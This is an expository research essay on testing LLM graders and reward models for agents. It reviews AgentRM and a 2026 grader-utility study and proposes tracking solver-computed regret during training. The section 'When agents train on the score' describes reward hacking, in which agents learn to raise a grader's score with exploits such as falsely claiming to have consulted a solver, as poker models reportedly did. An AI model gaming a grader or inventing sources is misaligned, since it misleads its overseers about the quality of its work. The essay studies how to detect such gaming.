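Some simulated tasks are too complex for a program to compute exact values, but it can still estimate them. In Xia, Fan and colleagues' *AgentRM* (2025), a language-model agent shops on a simulated website, moves objects around a simulated house or carries out science experiments in text. To estimate the value of a situation, a program has the agent continue from there to the end many times and averages the rewards, which range from 0 to 1. It uses tree search to do more runs on promising branches. Xia and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict these estimates.

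Unlike the exact values in poker, the estimates assume that the agent continues to play as it usually does, so a good step can get a low value because this agent tends to follow it with mistakes. The estimates are also noisy. The training data included situations with as few as three visits, and if an agent succeeds half the time, the average of three independent runs has a standard error of 29 percentage points. Researchers who use such values to test a grader should leave out pairs whose values differ by less than the noise.

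Xia and colleagues also tried an untrained judge, LLaMA-3-8B, which they asked to choose the trajectory that was better and closer to solving the task. They checked both the judge and the reward model on six other kinds of task. Here they used progress through human-annotated subgoals as the reference instead of the tree-search value, and included only pairs of situations whose progress differed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column compares the attempt the judge chose from five complete ones with the agent's single default attempt.

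| Task | Judge's accuracy on pairs | Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Change in task score with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQuery (looking up information) | 81.4% | 72.9% | +7.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 70.7% | 65.4% | −14.8 |
| Maze | 65.8% | 94.7% | +20.0 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid) | 65.7% | 77.0% | +6.2 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 46.0% | 64.9% | −2.2 |
| ToolOperation (to-do lists and spreadsheets) | 42.1% | 57.9% | +0.3 |

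The judge averaged 62% across these tasks, where guessing would give 50%. It did worse than guessing on two of them, even though the pairs excluded close calls. It did far better on looking up information than on spreadsheets, although both involve using software tools, so testing a judge in one domain can overstate its accuracy even in a similar one.

Accuracy on pairs was also a poor guide to how useful the judge was, with a rank correlation of only 0.26 between accuracy and the change in task score across the six tasks. The planning puzzles had the second-highest accuracy but the largest loss. Part of that loss may not be due to the judge, because choosing with the trained reward model also lowered the score there, by 4.4 points. The five attempts were sampled randomly and may have been worse on average than the default one. Several test sets are also tiny, with 25 mazes and 20 text adventures.

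Across all nine tasks, choosing with the judge scored 52.1, compared with 52.7 for the default attempt and 61.5 for choosing with the reward model. Xia and colleagues conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model can't guide agents effectively without training, but this conclusion is about one small, old model with a general prompt. Their progress measure also penalizes steps that gather useful information without completing a subgoal, although a decision-quality rubric should reward such steps. A better test would compare a current grader's rubric scores directly with the tree-search values, which the method already produces.

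### When agents train on the score

A grader that works well on ordinary responses may stop working once agents train on its scores, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Suppose that 1% of an agent's responses contain something that always gets full marks, such as a confident claim to have consulted a solver, and that these responses are no better than average. If the grader ranks pairs of other responses correctly 80% of the time, including these responses lowers its accuracy only to 79.4%, a drop that almost no validation study would detect.

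But an agent that chooses the highest-scoring of 40 responses will have at least one such response available in 33% of problems. Training can go further. A common form of reinforcement learning balances reward against a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. If the exploit starts as a share $p$ of responses and earns $\Delta$ more reward than the others, which all earn the same, its share after full optimization is

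$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

If $p$ is 1%, full marks are 1.0 and an ordinary score is 0.6, the share rises to 36% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 97% when $\beta$ is 0.05. A flaw that was negligible in the validation data can therefore dominate the trained agent's output.

Earlier examples of such flaws include the rewarded inference in *ImpossibleRubrics* and the poker models that learned to cite solver output they didn't have. Neither experiment tracked both a decision-quality score and exact regret while agents trained on the score.

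In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether more accurate graders produce better models. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B grading each response against a rubric. They varied how the grader worked and compared its accuracy with the trained models' test scores.

One experiment compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Across both graders, ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, ratings would do better in at least 10 about 23% of the time. The average advantage with GPT-OSS-20B was also small, about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to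 1.

The two accuracy figures are calculated differently. For true-or-false verdicts, accuracy is the share that matches a majority vote of three stronger models. For ratings, it is 1 minus the average distance from those models' mean rating, so a rating off by one point still counts as 90% right. The conclusion that less accurate judgments can train better models may therefore be partly due to this difference in measurement.

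Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings to fewer ties. Their training method compares eight responses to the same question, and if all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. But one of their results counts against this explanation. On medical questions, 69.4% of the pairs of responses from Qwen3-1.7B were tied when GPT-OSS-20B gave only a verdict, compared with 34.8% when it gave an explanation first. The trained models still did about equally well, scoring 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench, so fewer ties may help but don't guarantee a better result.

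Having the grader give its verdict before its explanation produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage was clearest for the smaller grader, perhaps because a mistaken explanation can lead a weak grader to the wrong verdict. Grading every criterion in one call made that grader more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list. It also increased ties. On scientific questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the share of groups with no difference in reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. For a four-criterion decision rubric, separate calls seem worth the extra compute.

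Zhang and colleagues also had graders select the best of several responses, without any training. The average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, a ratio of 2.2. If scores and quality are normally distributed with a fixed correlation, the ratio should be about 2.1. So there is no sign, by the study's measure, that selecting from more candidates exploits the grader.

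That measure is a score from another grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored all the final responses against the same rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the three models that supplied the reference labels. If it shares a weakness with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to exploit that weakness would get a higher test score. The study shows that accuracy on fixed responses doesn't reliably predict how useful a grader is for training, but the study couldn't detect an exploit that works on both graders.

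### Measuring regret during training

A simulator can detect such an exploit, because an agent can't lower the regret a solver calculates by wording its answer more persuasively. Researchers would train an agent on the rubric score alone and save copies of it during training. They would then give each copy new problems, have the grader score its answers, and use the solver to calculate its regret. If the average score keeps rising after regret has stopped falling, the agent is learning to raise its score without making better decisions.

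Regret should stay out of the reward and out of any decision about when to stop training, or it will no longer be an independent check. A second run trained directly on regret would show how much improvement was possible. If that agent also stops improving, the limit may be the agent's ability rather than the rubric.

Average regret is a better measure here than correlation, which can fall simply because training makes the responses more alike. The original responses are still worth keeping, because the grader can compare them with the trained agent's responses to the same problems. This would show whether the grader rates the new responses higher even when their regret is no lower.

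Some exploits depend on the game, such as always choosing the action that a grader overrates in poker. Others, such as inventing a source or listing alternatives without weighing them, would work equally well in a business plan. Researchers can test this by adding such text to open decisions without changing the choice or the supporting facts. A higher score would show that the grader's flaw carries over, even though nobody can calculate the best choice.
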